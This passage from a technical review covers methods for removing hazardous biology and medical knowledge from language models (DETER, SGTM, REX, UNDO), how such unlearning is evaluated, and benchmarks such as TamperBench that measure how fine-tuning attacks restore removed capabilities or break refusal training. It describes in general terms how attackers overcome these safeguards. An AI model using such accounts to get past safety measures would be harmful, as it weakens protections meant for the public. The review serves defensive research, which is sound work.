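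DETER's advantage looks smaller on exam questions than on research papers. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to 16 million tokens, which would cost about 33 cents. By then the DETER model was still worse at medical exam questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. So DETER delays recovery compared with token filtering, but only briefly on this measure. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining the two methods, which they have not yet tried.

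### What suppression does to biology

In the largest models, document filtering alone raised the error in predicting correct biology answers by 0.44, and DETER raised it by 0.59, so the filter caused most of the damage to biology performance. An increase of 0.59 means the model gives each token of a correct answer about 45% less probability on average. The increase was 4.09 for medicine, or 98% less probability, and 0.16 for general subjects, or 15% less.

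Smaller models lost more. At 113 million parameters, filtering alone raised the biology error by 0.49 and DETER raised it by 1.01. Part of the improvement with size may come from the weaker suppression step that Glarou and Jaggi used on the largest model. But the increase from DETER had already fallen to 0.70 at 521 million parameters, where they used the same step as on the smallest model.

They also varied when suppression began, keeping the total number of suppression steps the same. Starting late gave more protection. When suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining the 521-million-parameter model, recovery took 16 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times as many when it began at the start. Starting late also raised the error on biology more, by 1.02 instead of 0.70, so starting early looks like the better choice at that size for a developer who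 wants to keep the model's knowledge of biology. In the 113-million-parameter model, the difference in biology was smaller, at 1.18 against 1.01.

To explain why timing matters, Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, the features that support medical predictions have not yet separated from those that support everything else, so gradient ascent on medical text disrupts shared features too. These features may separate sooner in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the features inside their models, so this explanation is untested.

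Whether ordinary training and suppression shared the optimizer's running averages had a much larger effect on biology than the starting time. Most optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, use running averages of recent gradients to set the direction and size of the next step. If ordinary training and suppression share these averages, each kind of step carries over some of the other's gradients, so DETER keeps a separate set for each.

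In a model with 224 million parameters, sharing the averages raised the error on biology abstracts by 54.1, compared with 2.0 when they were separate. These figures measure how well the model predicts research abstracts, so they aren't comparable with the exam figures above. Error on general text rose by 0.09 either way, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the extra damage to biology. Sharing also made the model look far worse at medicine, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. With shared averages, recovery took 2.5 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times with separate averages. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, but two comparisons on a smaller model also showed that sharing did far more damage to biology.

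DETER increases pretraining computation by about 2%. The second set of averages increases memory use by a third to a half, which is probably the more serious problem for a large model.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

DETER changes weights that the whole model uses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead reserved a small part of the network for the forbidden subject and deleted it after training. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), refines an earlier technique called gradient routing. It works as follows:

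1. Before training, the developer reserves part of every transformer block. In the main experiment this was one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as forbidden, the whole network makes the prediction, but the developer sets the gradient to zero everywhere outside the reserved part. Only the reserved part learns.
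3. When the model trains on text that is confidently labelled as harmless, the developer switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. On all other text, the model trains normally.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The earlier technique also kept forbidden text from updating most of the network, but it blocked the gradient as it passed backwards through the layers, which distorted the updates to the reserved part. SGTM first computes every gradient correctly, then discards the forbidden text's gradients for parameters outside the reserved part.

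Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology (3.7% of the tokens), and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Then they fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

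The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and an ordinary model treated with RMU needed 13 million. The SGTM model's 92 million tokens equal about two-thirds of the biology in the whole training set, which contained about 137 million tokens of it. Even so, retraining a model this small would take about 14 minutes on an H100 and cost less than a dollar.

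This recovery took far more text than DETER's, but the tests differ too much to show that SGTM is stronger. DETER's attackers could gain just by learning how research papers are written, whereas the ordinary model in SGTM's test had already trained on the same kind of article used in the test.

The SGTM model was slightly worse than the filtered models on general text, and a model that is worse at everything might also relearn everything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general error was slightly higher than the SGTM model's. The SGTM model still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, so general damage does not explain most of its resistance. At first its error on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that it had lost some biology only superficially.

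The SGTM paper measures the damage to other knowledge by how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same error as the SGTM model. For general knowledge, it would need 5% or 6% less, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. For the three neighbouring subjects, it would need 38% less, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. SGTM therefore damages nearby knowledge more than removing biology articles alone, but much less than removing the neighbouring subjects as well.

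### When labels are wrong

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it is less affected by forbidden text that wasn't labelled. A filtered model learns from that text as an ordinary model would. Shilov and colleagues measured this advantage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the forbidden subject and deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled.

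With the reserved part deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English but only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

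Unlabelled Spanish text seems to change mostly the weights in the reserved part, even without masking. Labelled Spanish has already trained that part to handle Spanish, so the model relies on it heavily when processing more Spanish. When Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in a trained model, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved part than in the rest, while English text did the reverse.

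Some leakage is hard to avoid, because the rest of the network still learns every general feature that can be learned from harmless text. In the story experiment, training on either language also updated the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens when they enter the network), which the developer keeps. Filtering with perfect labels still removed Spanish slightly better than SGTM did, and SGTM had a higher error on English than filtering in nearly all the tests. SGTM is worth its drawbacks mainly when the labels are unreliable, as they usually are for a subject spread across many ordinary documents.

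In principle, a developer could also keep two versions of the model, one with the reserved part for approved users and one without it. Standard SGTM does this badly because, even before deletion, the model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Looser masking reduced that gap to 30%, and deletion still removed most of the biology knowledge.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

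SGTM has to be applied from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that already have the knowledge. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP block into many smaller networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time, plus a shared expert.

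The developer begins by running hazardous and ordinary text through the model and counting how often the router picks each expert. For expert $i$, they compute the difference between the two frequencies:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{ordinary}}$$

In each layer, the developer copies the eight experts with the largest difference, because choosing by $f_i^{\text{hazardous}}$ alone would tend to pick general-purpose experts. The copies become the removable experts, and the developer scales the originals down to between 30% and 70% of their strength.

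The model then trains on ordinary and hazardous text. Ordinary text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off, while hazardous text can update only the copies. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and other tokens elsewhere. In four of their six experiments, Jin and colleagues left the copies unchanged during this stage, so the method worked by duplicating the knowledge and letting the original experts lose it.

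Finally, the developer removes the copies from the model and applies a mild form of RMU to the experts that remain. The developer can keep the removed experts and reattach them for approved users. Reattaching them to the Qwen model raised its hazardous biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, close to the original 83.2%, so they held much of what the model needed to answer the questions.

A control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, supports this. Deleting the copies lowered the score on hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9% on average.

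### What stays behind when the experts go

That 64.3% is still far above chance. The training stage never changes the attention layers, the embeddings or the shared experts, and those contain some of the relevant knowledge. The original experts also forget only partly. Jin and colleagues therefore depend on RMU for much of the reduction before fine-tuning. The table follows the scores on hazardous biology, in percent. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which they had removed the life sciences:

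| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| The same, but fine-tuned with copies attached, which are then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fifth row, where the copies seem to absorb much of the hazardous knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise bring back. This is useful for a developer who still has to turn a base model into a chat model before release. But someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the copies, so the fourth row better shows what their fine-tuning would do.

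For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the fourth row is almost identical to the second, so harmless fine-tuning returned both models roughly to where deletion alone had left them. This suggests that RMU only suppressed the remaining knowledge and that the lasting benefit came from deleting the experts. Deletion helped, since models with RMU alone recovered 16 points more. But Jin and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on hazardous text, so their results don't show how much effort an attacker would need to recover the knowledge.

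The damage to nearby knowledge is large. In the Qwen model, deletion and RMU together lowered the average score on ten biology and health subjects from 86.9% to 66.9%, while the average on all other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. The other two models also lost about 20 points in biology and health. When the target was computer security, scores in ordinary computer science fell by 15 to 23 points. Qwen's MMLU score fell by 5.2 points from the original model's. The paper's summary reports a change of less than three points, but that compares the model with and without its removable experts.

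The models retained more of their ability to learn from benign fine-tuning. After direct fine-tuning, the models without hazardous biology followed instructions slightly better than the fine-tuned originals. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned with the copies attached, biology and health scores also rose somewhat, reaching 72.8% for Qwen.

### Two models with the same outputs

REX leaves most of the original weights in place, and the table shows how much of a removed capability can return through them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this problem, which tested what happens when unlearning looks perfect from the model's outputs.

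They trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The English-only model was the teacher. For each position in the text, the student minimised the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and its own $q$:

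$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This is zero when the student gives every token $v$ the same probability as the teacher. One student started as the bilingual model and another as a randomly initialised network. Both trained on English and Korean text until their outputs almost exactly matched the teacher's, so the bilingual model became as bad at Korean as a model that had never learned it.

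Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on about eight million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates. The once-bilingual student relearned Korean much faster than the others learned it at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, using a teacher that had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division, and got the same pattern.

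This is strong evidence that no test of a model's answers can show that a capability is gone, because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Training that starts from a capable model presumably finds a nearby setting that suppresses the skill without erasing it. A random network never had the features specific to Korean, and distillation from a teacher that can't use Korean can't add them.

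### Distilling an unlearned model

Developers don't usually have a teacher model that never learned the unwanted capability, because they would have to pretrain one on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues instead made a teacher by applying one of three standard unlearning methods to the original model, then distilled it into a randomly initialized network of the same size.

The distilled models relearned the removed capability much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on the teacher, though. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left a teacher that could still do about 7% of multiplication and division problems, and whose accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen from 87.5% to 62%. Its student relearned faster than the students of better teachers. A student can also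 learn only what its teacher can still do, so it will inherit any harm that unlearning did to related subjects.

Training a random network from scratch is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for unlearn, noise, distil on outputs. The developer unlearns the capability as before, but then only partly damages the model's weights and uses distillation to repair them. The damaged weights are

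$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\beta\,N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. When $\alpha$ is 0, nothing changes. When both are 1, the result is a fresh random network.

Suppose a weight has the value 0.5, the noise drawn for it is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The damaged weight is then

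$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212.$$

Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the weight. In the experiments too, $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$, and UNDO could work without noise.

The undamaged unlearned model serves as the teacher for the damaged one. In the main experiments, distillation continued until the student had regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to be kept, or had trained on all the pretraining data once. The data needs no labels. On Korean text, the teacher's predictions are close to random, so the student learns nothing useful about the language from them.

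### What more computation buys

Raising $\alpha$ makes the model more robust but requires more computation. Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 matches a model that has only gone through unlearning and 1 matches a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation used for distillation, and even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. For multiplication and division, robustness didn't improve meaningfully until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55.

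At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain it. It also required labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a perfect filter has to classify all of it. But Lee and colleagues counted computation in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. By the earlier arithmetic, this adds two operations to the usual six per parameter per token. If the steps process equal numbers of tokens, the true figure is between 80% and 107%, so the saving in computation could disappear, though the saving in labels would remain.

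Over 500 steps of relearning Korean and arithmetic, UNDO deteriorated much less than either SAM or RepNoise, the defence described earlier that turns representations of harmful text into noise.

UNDO's results were less impressive on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, with an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and no noise. It slowed relearning of hazardous biology and computer security under their attacks, but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model needed more repair, because they distilled it on text amounting to only 0.015% of its original pretraining data. That is plausible, but no one has yet demonstrated full-strength UNDO on a model people use.

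Even at full strength, UNDO is meant only to match a model trained on filtered data. Capabilities are reportedly easy to recover in filtered models, so they should be easy to recover in distilled ones too.

### When each method is possible, and who pays

The choice between these methods depends largely on how far training has gone. The table gives the developer's extra cost alongside the attacker's:

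| Method | When the developer can use it | Developer's extra cost | Attacker's cost in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETER | during pretraining | 2% more computation and 33–50% more memory | about 4 cents |
| SGTM | from the start of pretraining | performance equal to 5–6% less pretraining | about 92 cents |
| REX | after pretraining, on mixture-of-experts models | 210–270 million tokens of training for biology, plus RMU | not tested with hazardous text |
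| UNDO | after pretraining | up to 60–80% of the steps in a full retraining | close to that of a filtered model at full strength |

The figures for attackers' effort come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They are also low partly because the models were small.

DETER and SGTM need little compute compared with pretraining, but only an organisation that pretrains its own models can use them. As with filtering, correcting a badly chosen forget set afterwards means pretraining again. DETER is more flexible when a developer recognises the danger late, because it can start partway through pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi began suppression 60% of the way through pretraining a 113-million-parameter model on unfiltered data, and this still made medical knowledge harder to recover. The balance between protection and general performance was much better when they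 had also filtered the data.

Anyone who has the weights can use REX and UNDO, including a company that builds on another developer's published model. UNDO at full strength could cost such a company nearly as much as pretraining. It is much more attractive to a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, because unlearning the capability in the large model first adds very little to the cost.

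Users are also worse off, mostly because the model loses knowledge close to what was removed. The Qwen model would be a much worse assistant for a biology teacher after REX, and fine-tuning it on biology to repair this might also bring back what Jin and colleagues removed. Neither Glarou and Jaggi nor Shilov and colleagues measured how well their models learn harmless tasks. This ability is least certain for subjects close to the removed one, since a vaccine laboratory fine-tuning a DETER model would need some of the medical features that the developer suppressed throughout pretraining.

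## Testing what the model has lost and whether the protection lasts

Whichever method developers use, they still have to check the finished model against the goal they set. They should run four checks in this order: general tests, tests of neighbouring knowledge, harmless fine-tuning on several tasks, and an outsider's attempt to bring the capability back. The order matters because a model that has lost most of its general ability can look well protected, since it gives few useful answers to harmful requests and may learn badly from any data. A developer who started by trying to bring the capability back could mistake this damage for resistance to relearning.

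### General tests

The first test compares the altered model with the original on general exams, before anyone fine-tunes either. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *TamperBench*, a shared set of attacks and tests for open-weight models. They used a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the inventors of TAR, the defence described earlier that trains against simulated attacks. The TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, while the original scored about 45%.

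Part of that drop came from formatting. The TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong. When a language model marked the answers instead, the score rose to 24%, so most of the loss was real. The loss is proportionally much larger than the one Tamirisa and colleagues reported on MMLU. A reviewer should therefore also use a harder exam than the original paper did, and read some of the answers.

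Testing a model's usefulness only after fine-tuning can also miss damage that a defence has already done. T-Vaccine, another defence, was originally tested for usefulness only after the model had been fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. When Hossain and colleagues rebuilt T-Vaccine on two Llama 3 models and tested them before any such fine-tuning, MMLU-Pro scores fell from around 40% to under 10%. The models copied example answers from the prompt, stopped early or gave wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues used the default settings, which may not suit these models.

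In the TamperBench experiments, when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by at least 10% as well in 79% to 89% of cases. This makes MMLU-Pro a useful check for general damage, but the figures don't show how often another ability declines while MMLU-Pro holds steady, so a second kind of test is still worthwhile.

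### Tests of neighbouring knowledge

The next subjects to test are the legitimate ones closest to the removed subject. *RippleBench* (2025) finds them systematically by searching Wikipedia for topics near the removed one, and defines a ripple effect as any unintended change in related knowledge. The evaluator can measure nearness by the number of links between two topics in a knowledge graph, by rank in the search results, or by the similarity of numerical representations of the two texts. The last two measures suit unlearning because many methods act on words that tend to occur together, even when the topics have no formal connection.

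Near-domain loss lowers scores most on topics closest to the removed one and less on more distant topics. DETER, for example, raised the error on biology answers nearly four times as much as it raised the error on general subjects. A drop of the same size on all topics suggests general damage. The questions should have the same format for every topic, since models can do much worse on written answers than on multiple choice. Reviewers should also count refusals, because a model that refuses to discuss vaccines may still contain that knowledge, and refusals are easier to fix than lost knowledge.

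### Equal outputs can hide different features

A model can pass both kinds of test and still respond differently to further training. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) examines how this happens when a developer deletes training data, for example after a privacy request. Researchers then judge success by comparing the model with one retrained without the deleted data, but they usually compare only the two models' predictions.

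Suppose each model has a single feature and a final layer, called a head, that multiplies the feature by a weight. For a certain input, the retrained model's feature has the value 1 and its weight is 1. The unlearned model's feature has the value 2 and its weight is 0.5. Both models output 1. Someone then fine-tunes only the heads on that input, with a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of 1 at the output. Each weight falls by the step size times the gradient times the feature:

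$$1 - 0.1\times 1\times 1 = 0.9, \qquad 0.5 - 0.1\times 1\times 2 = 0.3$$

The retrained model now outputs $0.9\times 1 = 0.9$ and the unlearned model outputs $0.3\times 2 = 0.6$. The change in output is proportional to the square of the feature, so the unlearned model's output changed four times as much.

Dolgova and colleagues proved a general version. Let two models agree on every input in a set, and update each head once on example $i$, with step size $\eta$ and output gradient $g_i$. If $F_i^{+}$ stands for a model's outputs on the whole set after that update, and $\Phi$ for a table with one row of features per input, then

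$$\sum_i \frac{\|F^{+}_{\text{retr},i}-F^{+}_{\text{unl},i}\|^2}{\eta^2\,\|g_i\|^2} = \big\|\Phi_{\text{retr}}\Phi_{\text{retr}}^{\top}-\Phi_{\text{unl}}\Phi_{\text{unl}}^{\top}\big\|^2$$

In the one-feature example, the left side is $(0.3/0.1)^2 = 9$ and the right side is $(1^2-2^2)^2 = 9$. Two models keep agreeing after every such update only if the right side is zero, which requires essentially the same features at the same strengths. The same problem appeared in practice with the two students described earlier that did not know Korean. Their outputs matched, but they relearned Korean at very different speeds.

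### When forgetting requires new features

Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case in which correct unlearning produces a model with a feature the original never had. Every example contains a shortcut, a number that gives away the answer, and two other numbers that are each useless without the other. In most examples, the answer depends on whether the signs of these two numbers match. In a small group, the rule is reversed, and the two numbers are large enough to cancel the pattern across the whole dataset.

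A model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. If the developer deletes the small group and retrains, the model learns the sign rule and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison, no matter how small the deleted group is.

Two unlearning methods that start from the original model do not reach the right balance between the shortcut and the new feature. One trains on random labels for the deleted examples, and the other also trains normally on the remaining examples. If the deleted fraction is $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the new feature's settles at $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$ with both methods. When 1% of the examples are deleted, the shortcut stays about 50 times as strong as the new feature. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining from scratch.

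The construction is artificial, but it explains how an unlearned model could end up with worse features for later tasks even if unlearning removed exactly what the developer intended.

### Eight methods and a flower test

To see what happens in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues trained a small image transformer, ViT-Tiny, to sort photographs into 100 classes, then deleted 20 of the classes. They applied eight unlearning methods and also retrained without the deleted classes. Then they froze each model's features and trained a new head to identify the 102 kinds of flower in a dataset called Flowers-102. They also measured how much of the retrained models' feature set was missing from each group of models on flower photographs, where 0 means nothing was missing:

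| Model | Accuracy on deleted classes (%) | Missing features | Flowers-102 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | 0.0 | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Original | about 100 | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8 | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| LTD | 0.0 | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| SalUn | 0.9 | 0.134 | 80.40 |
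| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 0.3 | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| AMUN | 2.1 | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 0.160 | 75.46 |

The retrained model learned flowers as well as the original did, so the damage came from the unlearning methods rather than from deleting the classes. Influence unlearning came within a point of retraining only because it had made the model forget almost nothing. The seven methods that did make the model forget lost about 5 to 15 points. Both the original and the retrained model started from a network already trained on a very large photograph collection, so the methods may well have damaged general features from that earlier training.

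Standard accuracy scores were a poor guide to how closely a model's features matched those of a retrained model. Representation unlearning came closest to retraining on the three usual measures (accuracy on the remaining training data, on the deleted data and on new test images), with an average gap of one percentage point, but its features on the deleted classes differed most from the retrained model's.

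That difference appeared when Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads on the remaining data plus half of the deleted examples. Representation unlearning then had one of the largest gaps from the retrained model. When they trained the new heads on the remaining data alone, every model scored zero on the deleted classes, including the one that had forgotten almost nothing. So a relearning test that uses none of the deleted examples can fail to distinguish a model that has forgotten them from one that has not.

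### Putting the missing features back

To test whether the missing features caused the poor transfer or only correlated with it, the researchers took those features' responses from a retrained model and added them to the unlearned model's representation in four steps of increasing size, training a new head after each step. For SalUn, this recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a second task, recognising cat and dog breeds, but adding the same number of random features did not.

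For the relearning test, the researchers also removed features that the retrained model lacked, and the unlearned model then behaved much more like the retrained one. Removing those features but adding random ones helped SalUn less and made AMUN worse. The results held on deleted examples that the researchers had not used to choose the features, and models unlearned with the other methods they tried (LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+) also behaved more like the retrained one. This is good evidence that the particular features matter, but it isn't a practical fix, because anyone who has the retrained model can simply use it.

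All of this concerns data deletion in small image models. A developer removing knowledge of weapons has a different aim and may accept a model that knows less than a retrained one would. Nobody has run the same comparison on a large language model. Retraining one even once is usually too expensive, and the measure of missing features used 20 models per group. The flower test takes little compute and needs no retrained model, since the original can serve as the comparison.

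### Harmless fine-tuning on several tasks

For a language model, the equivalent is to fine-tune the original and altered models on the same harmless tasks and record their scores throughout training. The tasks should vary in how closely they relate to the removed subject. If hazardous virology was removed, they might be summarising contracts, answering chemistry questions and interpreting vaccine trials. For at least one task, fine-tuning should update all the weights, because training only a new head or a small add-on may avoid the obstacle that a defence has created.

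The altered model can fail in several ways. It may level off at a lower score, as the image models did, which suggests that it lacks features the task needs. It may reach the same score but take more training steps, which a comparison of final scores, such as BECON's, would not show. Or training may become unstable and ruin the model, as with SpecDef.

The removed capability may also come back. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduced an unlearning method called K-FADE and tested it with 200 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, on harmless biology papers and on some of the hazardous material. K-FADE held up better than other methods on the Wikipedia text but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on related documents. The paper reports that none of the methods tested, including K-FADE, was robust to fine-tuning attacks. Applying the original unlearning update again restored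 some of the effect. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers could do this after every job, but this doesn't help once the weights are public.

The reviewer should test for the removed capability again after fine-tuning the model on each harmless task, especially the task closest to that capability. The reviewer should also retest refusals. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning alone left an undefended Llama model with an average harmfulness score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best published defence lowered this only to 0.26.

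### Setting up a fair relearning test

The last step is to measure how much effort it takes to restore the removed capability. Someone other than the method's inventor should do this, because inventors often improve a defence until it resists their own attacks, as with TAR.

An attack can fail because it is weak rather than because the protection works. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several ways of relearning facts about invented authors, and three of the five optimizers it tried were useless as tests. With one, no model recovered anything, and with another, every model lost its general usefulness. The researchers therefore discarded any setting in which no method recovered meaningfully. A reviewer can apply the same rule by running each attack on a control, such as the original model after simple unlearning. If the control doesn't relearn the capability while remaining usable,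 the attack can't be used to judge the defended model.

Gains from relearning can mislead when models start from different scores. If relearning raises one model from 25% to 45% and another from 40% to 50%, the second gains less but ends with a higher score. To avoid this problem, Xiao and colleagues saved many versions of each model during unlearning and compared pairs with nearly identical scores before the attack. Less knowledge still returned with their method, MCU, so its advantage did not come from a lower starting score. A reviewer who cannot match the starting scores should report the score after the attack as well as the gain.

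### TamperBench's results

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and published. The team ran nine kinds of attack and searched over 40 settings for each. They kept the setting that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. Without that limit, one attack cut a Qwen model's score from 59% to 18%.

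At least one attack succeeded on every model, producing a harmfulness score above 0.74. Four of the five published defences made little difference to the worst-case score. TAR lowered it from 0.88 to about 0.76, but also reduced general ability, as described above. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters had harmfulness scores similar to or higher than those of smaller models in the same families.

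They also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With T-Vaccine and CTRL, the Llama models lost most of their general ability, but their average harmfulness was still 0.70 or above. The training data may have caused the loss with CTRL, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture did similar damage.

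The inventors' claims may still have been accurate for the attacks they had in mind. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against this attack, a tuned version of the Booster defence cut harmfulness on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any model.

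These experiments tested models trained to refuse, which still have the dangerous knowledge. They do not show how well a model would hold up if its developer had filtered the training data or erased the features. The most useful comparison for those methods is on hazardous biology.

### Relearning biology, side by side

Rosati and colleagues gave nine unlearning methods and defences the same task. They counted the steps needed to raise each model's WMDP-Bio score to 60%, under five settings that differed only in learning rate. All nine methods started from the same Llama model. The table also includes that model without any defence and the *Deep Ignorance* model with filtered pretraining data:

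| Model | Score before (%) | Fewest steps to 60% | Result under the slowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48 | 10 | 60% after 93 steps |
| ELM | 20 | 20 | 60% after 120 steps |
| RMU | 26 | 23 | 56% after 510 steps |
| Circuit breaking | 25 | 23 | about 60% after 300 steps |
| RepNoise | 33 | 30 | 47% after 510 steps |
| SimNPO | 34 | 30 | 50% after 510 steps |
| NPO | 28 | 40 | 51% after 510 steps |
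| NPO with SAM | 28 | 43 | 46% after 510 steps |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 23 | 50 | 44% after 510 steps |
| TAR | 29 | 66 | 31% after 510 steps |
| *Deep Ignorance* (filtered) | 41 | 126 | 48% after 510 steps |

Under the slowest setting, seven of the nine methods kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps. A researcher who tried only that setting could have truthfully reported that these methods resisted more than 500 steps of relearning. But all nine methods failed within 66 steps when each was tested under the setting that was worst for it.

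The filtered model resisted longest, but it isn't a Llama model and may simply learn more slowly. In the short runs by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues described earlier, its unfiltered counterpart learned only slightly faster. A fair comparison would include the unfiltered model in the same table.

Rosati and colleagues also included their own method, SpecDef, in the comparison. They counted the model's collapse under every setting as a success, but that result isn't independent. The rest of the comparison is more credible because it is unflattering to RepNoise, which some of the same researchers had invented.

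### Claimed and measured resistance

Casper and colleagues describe the same problem across the field. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. As far as Casper and colleagues know, the most resistance that independent testers have found is to several hundred training steps. Defences that withstand more tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

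The contrast is somewhat smaller than it seems, because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. The TAR tests used 64 examples per step, so 500 steps would cover 32,000 examples. But the results still disagree when both are counted in steps. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR mostly withstood 500 steps, while Rosati and colleagues overcame it in 66.

The cause seems to be the choice of attacks more than measurement error. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that protection depended heavily on the kind of adaptation the developer had anticipated.

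### Costs that published evaluations leave out

The published evaluations of eight methods covered earlier all include general tests. They are much less complete on the other two costs:

| Method | Tests of neighbouring knowledge | Tests of harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RepSelect | 57 passages of biology text | none |
| TAR | none reported separately | economics texts, without the original model's gain |
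| BECON | none | final scores on three tasks |
| SpecDef | none | none, since it blocks all fine-tuning |
| *Deep Ignorance* | school and college biology, but not virology | exam questions |
| DETER | biology exams and abstracts | none |
| SGTM | three neighbouring subjects | none |
| REX | ten biology and health subjects | general instructions |

None of the eight evaluations compares how quickly the altered and original models learn a legitimate task closely related to the removed subject. A vaccine laboratory would want that comparison when deciding whether to build on such a model. TamperBench doesn't provide it either. Its software includes a biology test, but the published experiments measure usefulness only with MMLU-Pro. They also fine-tune models on harmless data, but to test whether safeguards erode, not how well the models learn.

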